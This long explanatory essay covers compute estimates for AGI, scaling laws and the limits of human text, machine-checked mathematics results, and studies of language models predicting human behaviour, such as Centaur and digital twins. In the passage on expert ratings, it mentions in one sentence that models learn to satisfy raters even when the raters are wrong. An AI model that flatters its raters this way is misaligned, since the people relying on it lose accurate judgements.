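Carlsmith wrote his report partly to help his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who used brain estimates in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to work out how much computing it might take to train a single very capable system. Her anchors are total numbers of operations, whereas the computing needed to run a population is measured in operations per second.

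The lifetime anchor is the number of operations one brain performs from birth to age 32. This is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second the total is 10²⁴ operations. The evolution anchor is the number performed by the nervous systems of our animal ancestors over the course of evolution. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a tiny worm, or 10⁴ operations a second. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ operations. At the same rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, humanity performs the lifetime total every eighth of a second, but would need almost 400 million years to reach the evolution total.

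Developers now have enough computing power to perform the lifetime anchor's 10²⁴ operations many times over. At its peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform that many in under eight minutes. Nobody has trained an AGI anywhere near that quickly, so a lifetime's worth of operations does not seem to be enough with today's methods. Cotra expected this and gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

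People who think intelligence belongs to groups object more basically that both anchors leave out the computing it took people to work out what they know. The lifetime anchor assumes that language, arithmetic and all other human knowledge already exist for the child to learn. The evolution anchor counts the computing needed to evolve brains that can learn these things, but not the long collective effort of discovering them.

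The same arithmetic can estimate the computing needed to reproduce all the thinking in human history. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. If each had used a full 10²⁴ operations, the total would be about 10³⁵. This is an overestimate, since a large share of them died as children. The installed AI chips could perform about 10³⁰ operations in a year. If that capacity grew 2.6× a year, it would take about twelve years to reach 10³⁵ operations a year.

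Rerunning history would take more computing, because people made many of their discoveries by growing crops, smelting ore and catching diseases, and the simulation would need a world in which they could do so. But a developer who trains a model on human writing starts with the results of those 10³⁵ operations that people wrote down.

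## What language models learn from the record of human culture

Developers train a language model by having it assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. They then adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns much of what the writers knew. Suppose a text says that a ship bears 274° from a lighthouse, then gives the bearing of the lighthouse from the ship. A model that has learned to subtract 180 will predict the second bearing, 94°, much better than one that has only memorised phrases.

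A model trained on text learns the method without making the voyages, so the sceptics are right that this training skips the process that produced the knowledge. How much this limits the model depends on how much it can learn from text and whether it can learn from anything else.

### The scaling law of 2022

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured how prediction improves with more text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

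L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The loss L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among e², or about 7.4, equally likely tokens.

E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody could always guess a writer's next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

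Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later read the data off one of the original charts and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The published values were rounded, and the fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The table applies the corrected formula to a model like Gopher, to bigger models trained on the same text, and to a model of Gopher's size trained on ten times as much text.

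| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| 2.8 trillion | 300 billion | 0.023 | 0.132 | 1.972 |
| Unlimited | 300 billion | 0 | 0.132 | 1.949 |
| 280 billion | 3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.057 | 1.924 |

Even with unlimited parameters, a model trained on 300 billion tokens can't reach a loss below 1.949, because the last term of the formula depends only on the amount of text. The Gopher-sized model trained on ten times as much text has a lower loss than that.

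Hoffmann's team tested the idea by training Chinchilla with as much computing power as Gopher, but with only 70 billion parameters and on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Besiroglu and colleagues put the best ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio hardly changes with the computing budget as long as a and b are nearly equal.

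The formula is less reliable as a forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in computing power widened. The loss also measures only how well a model predicts text, and a small fall in loss might matter much more for some skills than for others.

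Developers can get more out of the same text by training on it repeatedly or by using better training methods. According to a preliminary analysis in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a better method has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a constant. If a method cuts the part of the loss caused by limited text by 10%, and the exponent relating that loss to the amount of text is 0.235, the effect equals having (1/0.9)^(1/0.235), or about 1.6, times as much text. Training can still extract only so much from a fixed body of text, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes diminishing returns as training approaches that limit.

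### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think this dependence on human text makes models comparable to print, markets and bureaucracies. A price, for example, summarises what many buyers and sellers know, so a baker can respond to a bad harvest without having heard about it. In their view, a language model similarly provides an incomplete but useful summary of written culture, which people can search and recombine. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

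They conclude that it is a mistake to see these models as intelligent agents, and that more data and computing power won't turn them into AGI. In their view, agents perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs and set new goals, whereas models only sample text and make things up because they have "no conception of truth and falsity".

The comparison with markets is useful, but it doesn't support the conclusion by itself. A sailor's apprentice also depends on what earlier people worked out, and the apprentice is clearly an agent. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes language models as both products of cultural evolution and new agents within it, whose recombinations of existing ideas could lead to substantial innovation. Developers have also connected models to tools that let them run a program or a search and respond to the result, which is a limited form of acting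 on the world.

Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't discover truths for itself, since human brains do, but they considered the attempts they knew of very far from human ability. One of them, James Evans, later co-wrote the 2026 paper in which he and his coauthors expect an intelligence explosion to come from societies of AI agents. Seeing models as cultural technology is therefore compatible with very different forecasts.

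### Imitation and innovation

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist and another of the four, bases her part of the argument on experiments with children. She distinguishes imitation, which passes on what people already know, from innovation, which gets new knowledge from the world. Imitation can include some generalising, as when someone who has used a short ladder to reach a shelf infers that a taller one will reach a higher shelf. Innovation requires going further beyond what one has seen or heard.

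In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) tested this on children aged three to seven, adults and five language models. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The right answer is the teapot, because one can trace its round base. The ruler is tempting because people associate it with compasses. To test imitation, the researchers also asked which of the three objects goes best with a compass, and the right answer to that question is the ruler.

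| | Picked the associated object when asked what goes together | Picked the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Children (42) | 88% | 85% |
| Adults (30) | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Every model did worse at solving the problems than at matching objects. The oldest OpenAI model tested, text-davinci-003, scored far below the 33% that guessing would produce, which fits Gopnik's idea that models follow associations in text. But GPT-4 scored only about 9 points below the children, and that gap narrowly misses statistical significance if one treats the two scores as independent. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so the study can't show how current models perform.

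In another experiment, the researchers invented a machine called a blicket detector, which lights up and plays music when someone puts a certain block or combination of blocks on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by playing with the machine. ChatGPT and two Google models failed to work it out when the researchers described the children's trials to them in words.

This is a good test of innovation because a new machine has no established use to copy. It isn't perfect, since some models cited the researchers' earlier papers on blicket detectors. The children also chose their own trials, while the models were only given written descriptions of them, so it is unclear whether the models failed because they had learned from text or because they couldn't experiment. Two programs that learned by trial and error also did badly, even after far more practice than the children had.

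Yiu and colleagues concluded that machines may need more than large amounts of text and images to match a child's innovations. They suggested that systems that act and learn from the consequences might come closer. Developers have since added a version of this kind of learning.

### The argument that data limits any mind

*Limits to Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that data limits intelligence in both brains and computers. It starts from Henrich's work on how groups accumulate knowledge. In this account, individual humans are hardly more intelligent than chimpanzees, but they constantly imitate one another, so discoveries build up. For example, schoolchildren now easily learn numerals that no Roman invented in centuries.

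The essay then applies the scaling laws to minds in general. It treats the number of parameters as the amount of thinking a mind does and the number of tokens as the amount it has observed. As in the table for Gopher, extra thinking helps less and less if the observations stay the same. New observations come from slow trial and error in the real world, where most attempts fail. So a machine can't know how to do something unprecedented without first trying and failing, however fast it thinks.

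DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero took only days to surpass what people had learned about Go over centuries. The essay treats this apparent counterexample as a special case, because playing against itself gave the program practically unlimited data and left the size of the model as the only real constraint. This was possible because Go was designed with rules that a computer can simulate, unlike the rest of reality.

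This is an argument against a machine suddenly becoming all-powerful. The essay accepts that machines could be more intelligent than people, and warns that groups of AI agents could build up a culture of their own. Its claim about chimpanzees is exaggerated, since it also says that human brains have evolved to absorb culture quickly. The analogy with the scaling law is also loose. The number of parameters doesn't fix how much a model thinks, because a model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

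In later comments, tangerine, who wrote the essay, replied that such reasoning models can think only because they have absorbed so many examples of human thinking. Tangerine also argued that trial-and-error training contributes little, because developers use less computing power for it and models learn less from each example.

Developers may be close to using up public human text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the supply at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repeated use, and projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. By the paper's calculations, the largest training sets then had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years (log 30 / log 2.4).

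It is less clear how much that last stretch of text would help. In the corrected formula, the loss from limited text is 0.037 at 10 trillion tokens and 0.011 at 300 trillion. The formula can't be trusted so far beyond the experiments behind it. If it did hold, a large model trained on all the text would predict writing almost perfectly, and more of the same text would hardly help, so further progress would have to come from somewhere else.

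### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as calculations, programs that must pass tests, and formal proofs. The model attempts each problem many times, the computer marks the attempts, and the developers adjust the model to make the kinds of steps that led to success more likely.

Text still matters because a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from success. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one correct solution, but when p is zero, more attempts don't help. So tangerine has a point that reasoning models build on the human thinking they have read. Tangerine's other point, that trial and error is inefficient, matters less when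 each attempt takes little computing power, and developers can choose to use more.

In mathematics, the checking is often done with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, an article in the Czech newspaper e15, explains that AI companies chose mathematics partly because proofs can be checked this way. The model proposes proofs, Lean rejects the faulty ones, and the rest can serve as training data without the errors that make training on other models' output risky.

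This makes mathematics resemble Go, even though mathematics is not a game, so AlphaGo Zero's situation is less special than *Limits to Learning* suggests. The essay's argument remains strong where new knowledge requires new observations. But more thinking can produce a great deal of knowledge that follows from what people already know and is too hard for them to work out.

### Mathematics beyond the record

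The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had only found existing papers that solved problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. An OpenAI manager had announced in October 2025 that the model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them "open" because he didn't know of a solution. Finding the papers was useful, but it was what one would expect of a cultural technology.

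The evidence from 2026 is much stronger. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and had then solved the only one left that no AI had solved. The people who wrote the problems knew the answers, so a high score shows great skill but not a discovery.

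OpenAI has also claimed many discoveries. On 6 October 2026, it released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, written mostly by a model it hasn't made public. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group of results answers one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems. It left out results it considered insignificant, so the model may have solved more.

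Mathematicians have checked only part of this. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a wrong sign in one that the other two relied on, and revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and one of the thirty was verified in Lean.

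At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, perhaps serious ones. This is good evidence that the model produced a substantial amount of new mathematics, though nobody yet knows how much.

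Someone still has to check that the Lean code proves the theorem people care about. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a prize of $1 million. According to e15, about 10,000 cooperating agents worked on it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written paper don't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem also accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

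The most carefully examined result concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory is mathematically sound, which is half of another million-dollar problem. A committee of five outside physicists, chosen by OpenAI, compared the Lean version with the official problem and accepted it on 10 November. The committee published about a million lines of code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which the members said they "do not claim to fully understand".

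Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that the proof extends methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If so, a shortage of skilled work delayed the proof, and a machine supplied that work without first spending years in a community of mathematical physicists. The machine also needed Balaban's publications to build on. Witten sees no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

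These results are the best evidence so far against the view that models can only pass on what people have already written. They fit Gopnik's more careful claim that text alone may not be enough, since checking supplied something that text doesn't. The mathematical community still has to understand the proofs. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems, and who would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. A correct proof that nobody understands gives people a fact but few ideas they can use elsewhere, though another machine might be able to build on it.

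### Where checking is slow

Few fields have anything like Lean. Software comes closest because programmers can write tests, and e15 predicts that companies will use formal proofs to check chip designs and aircraft control systems. In most of science, researchers check their ideas by experiment.

Suppose a model needs 10,000 checked attempts to improve at a task. If each check takes ten seconds, one computer can finish them in 28 hours. If each check is a two-week laboratory experiment, one laboratory will need about 385 years, and a thousand laboratories working in parallel will need 20 weeks. Learning from such slow checks is therefore possible but expensive, and it costs less if the model learns more from each experiment.

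Credit for a prominent recent discovery in biology is disputed. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, Claude had years of human observations to work from, and the discovery is better evidence that models can help people who have data than that models can make discoveries without such people.

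Some kinds of judgement cannot be settled by experiment. When physicists dismiss a fringe paper, for example, nobody may ever establish that they were right. Developers can train a model on experts' ratings, but experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree. The model also learns to satisfy the raters, even when they are wrong. Human communities have the same problem and correct some of their errors only decades later, when new evidence arrives.

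## How well models predict individual people

A language model can learn from text how people in general write and argue, but that may not be enough to predict what a particular person will do next. Simulating a group by simulating its members requires such predictions, and researchers have two main ways to get them.

One method is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Researchers write out records of human choices as text and train the model to predict each choice, much as it earlier learned to predict the next token. This produces a model of people in general, or at least of people who take part in experiments.

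The other method is prompting, which does not change the model's parameters. Researchers put one person's interview or survey answers into the model's input, add a new question, and ask how that person would answer. This is the usual way to make a digital twin.

### Centaur

The best-known result of fine-tuning is Centaur. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., 2025) describes it as able to predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. The researchers fine-tuned it on Psych-101, a collection of data from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Each record covers one participant's whole session. In one experiment, participants learn which trees grow best in each of two gardens. The record gives the instructions and then, for every tree, how leafy and branchy it was, which button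 the participant pressed to plant or reject it, and the points earned.

Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They froze its parameters and added a few new ones. Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input X by a matrix W, the same layer of Centaur computes:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Training changes only L₁ and L₂, and α sets how much they contribute. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. L₁ has only 8 columns and L₂ has 8 rows, so together they contain about 131,000. Across the whole model, the added matrices came to 0.15% of the parameters, and training took about five days on a single chip. The loss included only the human choices, so the model learned to predict what participants chose, not the wording of the instructions.

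The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with unmodified Llama and with standard cognitive models, each of which psychologists design for one kind of task, such as learning from rewards or choosing between gambles. The score is the average of −ln p over people's choices, the same measure used for text prediction. Lower scores are better.

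| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions, a subject left out of the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | not tested |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64% (e^−0.44), compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had such a model. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. A model can evidently learn to predict people better than chance on laboratory tasks like these, whatever the intractability theorem implies about behaviour in general.

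The margin somewhat overstates Centaur's advantage. An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (2024), reports that the researchers fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all participants. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately. Centaur receives as input everything a participant has done so far in the session, so it can adapt to that person. On the task with a third option, the cognitive model also had to use parameters from a two-option experiment. It scored 0.98, barely better than guessing among three options, which would score ln 3, or about 1.10.

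### Habits, instructions and memory

Some of Centaur's advantage may come from patterns in participants' past choices and have little to do with the tasks. For example, a participant who has pressed the left button five times in a row may well press it again, whatever the buttons mean. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested the task information and the choice history separately. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the text described no task, but did worse on other tasks when they removed the history.

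Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks where Centaur fits human behavior best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always answer J, or removed everything except the participant's button presses. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks after each of the first two changes, and on two tasks when given only the button presses. Liu and Ding think this shows that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

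Their results don't fully support their conclusion. Centaur did significantly worse in every altered condition, so it does use the information they removed. The instruction to answer J is also a poor test of understanding, because Centaur's job is to predict a person, and the record showed that this person did not always press J. A human forecaster who understood the instruction would have noticed that the participant was ignoring it.

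The runs with only button presses are more damaging, because Centaur beat specialised models on two tasks without any information about what the choices meant. A good score therefore doesn't prove that it has captured how people think about a task. The specialised models also evidently leave out habits that are easy to predict.

Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which players choose repeatedly between two slot machines. For the first 50 rounds, machine 1 pays out 80% of the time and machine 2 20%. Then the odds swap without warning. Suppose a player chooses machine 1 for 54 rounds and machine 2 for the remaining 46. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 98 times out of 99. But if the same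 rule is used to play the game, starting on machine 1, it will never switch to machine 2.

A standard cognitive model of this game, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, does switch. It keeps an estimate V of what each machine is worth, and after a result r (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) it updates the estimate for the machine it played:

V ← V + α(r − V)

It then chooses machine 1 with probability e^(βV₁) / (e^(βV₁) + e^(βV₂)). Namazova and colleagues set α to 0.5, β to 2.5 and both starting estimates to 0.5. A win on machine 1 in the first round raises V₁ to 0.75, which increases the probability of choosing that machine from 50% to 65%. When the odds swap, a run of losses lowers V₁ and the player switches to machine 2.

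The researchers used this rule to generate artificial players. Centaur predicted the players' choices better than Llama did. But when each model played by itself, Centaur adapted less to the swap than Llama did, and in some runs it never adapted. This shows a gap between predicting and generating behaviour, but it doesn't directly compare Centaur with people because the players were artificial.

Two other tests did use human data. In the horizon task, people explore unfamiliar options more when they have more rounds left. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as the cognitive model, but didn't show this pattern when it played by itself. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people must work out an unstated sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur, which wasn't trained on this test, made far more mistakes than people do, and the specialised model both predicted and simulated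 people's behaviour better.

Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on its own choices, with better results. On the horizon task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. Centaur and people could earn similar totals while behaving differently from one round to the next, and Namazova and colleagues measured that round-by-round behaviour. Even so, the two accounts of how Centaur explores are hard to reconcile.

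Centaur also lacks some human limits. O'Grady (2025), reporting for Science, describes critics who object that it recalls too many digits and gives superhuman reaction times. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found similar differences in their own tests. Better-than-human memory is a fault in a simulation of people. For example, a simulated sailor who never forgot a bearing would make a navigation team look more reliable than it is.

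### Simulating a person from an interview

Psych-101 contains little about who the participants were, so Centaur has to learn about each one from choices made earlier in the session. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) started with people's accounts of themselves. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a widely used survey of attitudes), took a personality test, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

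The second round matters because people don't always give the same answers twice. Researchers allow for this with normalised accuracy, which divides the share of a person's answers that the simulation matches by the share that the person repeats. If the person repeats 80% of their answers and the simulation matches 68%, the score is 0.68/0.80, or 85%.

According to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the original version of the interview study reported exactly that score. Anyone can score well by giving the most common answer to every question, so this doesn't mean that the simulations captured 85% of what distinguishes one person from another. Park and colleagues have since rerun their simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the first column of numbers in the table comes from this version. The last column uses a scale where 0% is the score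 from always giving the most common answer and 100% is the person's own consistency.

| Basis for predicting survey answers | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Progress beyond the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
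| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Knowing a person's age, sex, race, politics and similar details hardly improved the simulation's predictions, but a two-hour interview closed half the gap between a generic answer and the person's own consistency. This is a substantial improvement, though closing 50% of the gap sounds much less impressive than the 87% figure.

A simulation can also match a person's answers more often than the person matches their own. Suppose someone would answer yes to a question 80% of the time and no otherwise. Two of their answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A simulation that always answers yes matches them 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 80/68, or 118%. A high score can therefore reflect people's inconsistency as well as the simulation's quality.

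Some of the predictions needed little insight into the person. The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a conventional statistical method, matched 72.6% of answers using the survey answers but not the interviews, almost the same as the best prompted simulation. Unlike the simulation, though, this method had to be trained on other people's answers to the question it was predicting.

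In the economic games, simulations based on interviews and surveys predicted people's choices no better than assuming everyone made the average choice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for the average choice. People's choices differed from their own earlier ones by 0.21. The simulations tended to choose the option that earned the most money, which real players often did not. What people say about themselves seems to be a better guide to their other statements than to what they do when money is at stake.

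### Twins on unfamiliar questions

Peng and colleagues tested digital twins on a wider range of subjects. They built the twins from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies on topics such as privacy, luxury goods, fairness and hiring algorithms. The twins answered the same questions, and the researchers compared their answers with the people's on 164 outcomes.

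To measure accuracy, they divided the gap between the person's answer and the twin's by the range of possible answers, then subtracted the average result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to each question, which is high only if the twins' answers reflect the differences between people.

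| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins were no more accurate, within the margin of error, than a model given only 14 demographic facts. Their correlation was higher, at 0.197, but their answers still account for only about 4% of the differences between people (0.197² ≈ 0.04).

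Park's original study reported a much higher correlation. Peng and colleagues explain that Park's study compared answers across questions for each person, while theirs compares answers across people for each question. If everyone strongly favours clean water and opposes higher rents, twins that all give the average answers will correlate well across the two questions, but they won't show how people differ. A simulation of a committee needs those differences, because they are why its members disagree.

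The two studies also tested different kinds of prediction. Park's most accurate simulations used some survey answers to predict others in the same survey, although the researchers removed questions that overlapped too much. Peng's twins had to apply what was known about a person to unfamiliar subjects. The newer model may also have helped Park's team, since the two teams' twins differ in several ways. Both results fit the view that a twin becomes much less useful as the subject gets further from what the person has talked about.

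Twins whose predictions correlate only weakly with people's answers do little to reduce the number of human participants a study needs. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls replacing people with simulated answers unreliable, and considers combining the two instead. If researchers adjust human answers using predictions from plenty of twins, the variance of the estimated average can fall to 1 − r² of its original value at best, where r is the correlation between predictions and answers. With r at 0.197, asking 1,000 people and using twins would be at most as precise as asking 1,040 people without twins. Doubling the effective number of people would take a correlation of about 0.7. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that such savings have to cover the costs of modelling. Its own efficiency calculations leave out the original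 cost of collecting people's profiles.

### Why averages are easier than people

Models predict an experiment's average effect much better than they predict individual people's responses. For the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to each version of the material, and used the differences between the average responses as the predicted effects. These correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, equalling or beating human forecasters. A later version in Nature, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, notes that GPT-4's training data ended before many of the studies were published, so the model could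 not have learned those results from the published papers.

This is consistent with the twins' weak correlations. Suppose an advertisement raises support for a policy by 0.2 standard deviations, and researchers show it to half of the participants. Seeing the advertisement explains only about 1% of the variation in support (0.2²/4 = 0.01). Even if the exact effect were known, predictions based only on who saw the advertisement would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with individual answers.

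But with 1,000 people in each half, most of their differences cancel out in the averages, so the researchers can measure the effect with a standard error of about 0.045 standard deviations (√(2/1000)). A forecaster who knew the exact average effect of every experiment would therefore do perfectly on Hewitt's test and very badly on Peng's.

Some of the model's errors also cancel. If it overestimates support for the policy by ten points both with and without the advertisement, its estimate of the advertisement's effect is still right. Survey respondents also answer separately, so the model doesn't have to predict how they would influence one another.

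Simulated effects can be the wrong size even with a correlation of 0.85. In Park's five experiments, the simulated effects had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones, but in the best simulations they were typically 4.9 times too large. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who trusted such a simulation would recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed. Five experiments are a small sample, but other studies of simulated people have also found inflated effects.

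### Whether bigger models help

*SimBench* (2025) combines 20 datasets into one test of how well models predict the way a group's answers divide among the options. It compares 45 language models and finds that scores rise log-linearly with model size:

score = a + b log₁₀ N

Each tenfold increase in the number of parameters N adds the same b points, so going from 7 billion to 70 billion helps as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion. Larger models often also have more training text and better training, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from size. All 45 models date from 2025 or earlier, and even the best had limited ability. Models that did well also tended to be good at reasoning that requires a lot of knowledge.

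Instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow instructions and give helpful answers, can make it worse at simulating people. *SimBench* reports a trade-off between this training and reproducing the diversity of human opinion. Developers usually want a chatbot to give its best answer every time, but a simulated population should disagree as much as the real one.

The usual accuracy measures don't show whether a model reproduces the variation in people's answers. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. A model that always answers yes matches 60% of them but simulates a unanimous population. A model that answers yes at random 60% of the time reproduces the split but matches only 52% of individuals (0.6² + 0.4²). In Park's study, the standard deviation of simulated answers was only 70% of that of people's real answers when the simulations were based on demographic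 details. Adding the interviews and surveys raised this to 87%.

For fine-tuned models, size matters mainly when the task is new. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) concludes that a larger model is worth choosing for how well it transfers to other tasks, rather than how well it fits tasks like those in its training data. Binz and colleagues found the same with Minitaur, an 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur, which did well near its training data but generalised less reliably.

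More capable models may do little to improve twins if the twins lack information about the person. The interview simulations scored 85% in 2024 and score 87% with Claude Opus 5.5, although the figures may not be strictly comparable. Adding each person's survey answers to the interview raised the score more, from 87% to 92%.

### Predicting behaviour and explaining it

Even a model that predicted everyone perfectly might not explain how they think. *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that Centaur predicts well, but objects that nobody has put it through severe tests and that it lacks the most basic constraints on human thought. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* says that models of this kind "explain nothing about how a choice is generated".

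A model can predict a person's choices without correctly explaining them. Someone who keeps playing the same slot machine may have learned that it pays, or may simply tend to repeat their choices. Both explanations predict that the person will play it again, but they differ on what the person will do when it stops paying. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) examines this problem using artificial players with both influences built in at known strengths, so researchers can check whether a model that predicts better also leads them to the right explanation.

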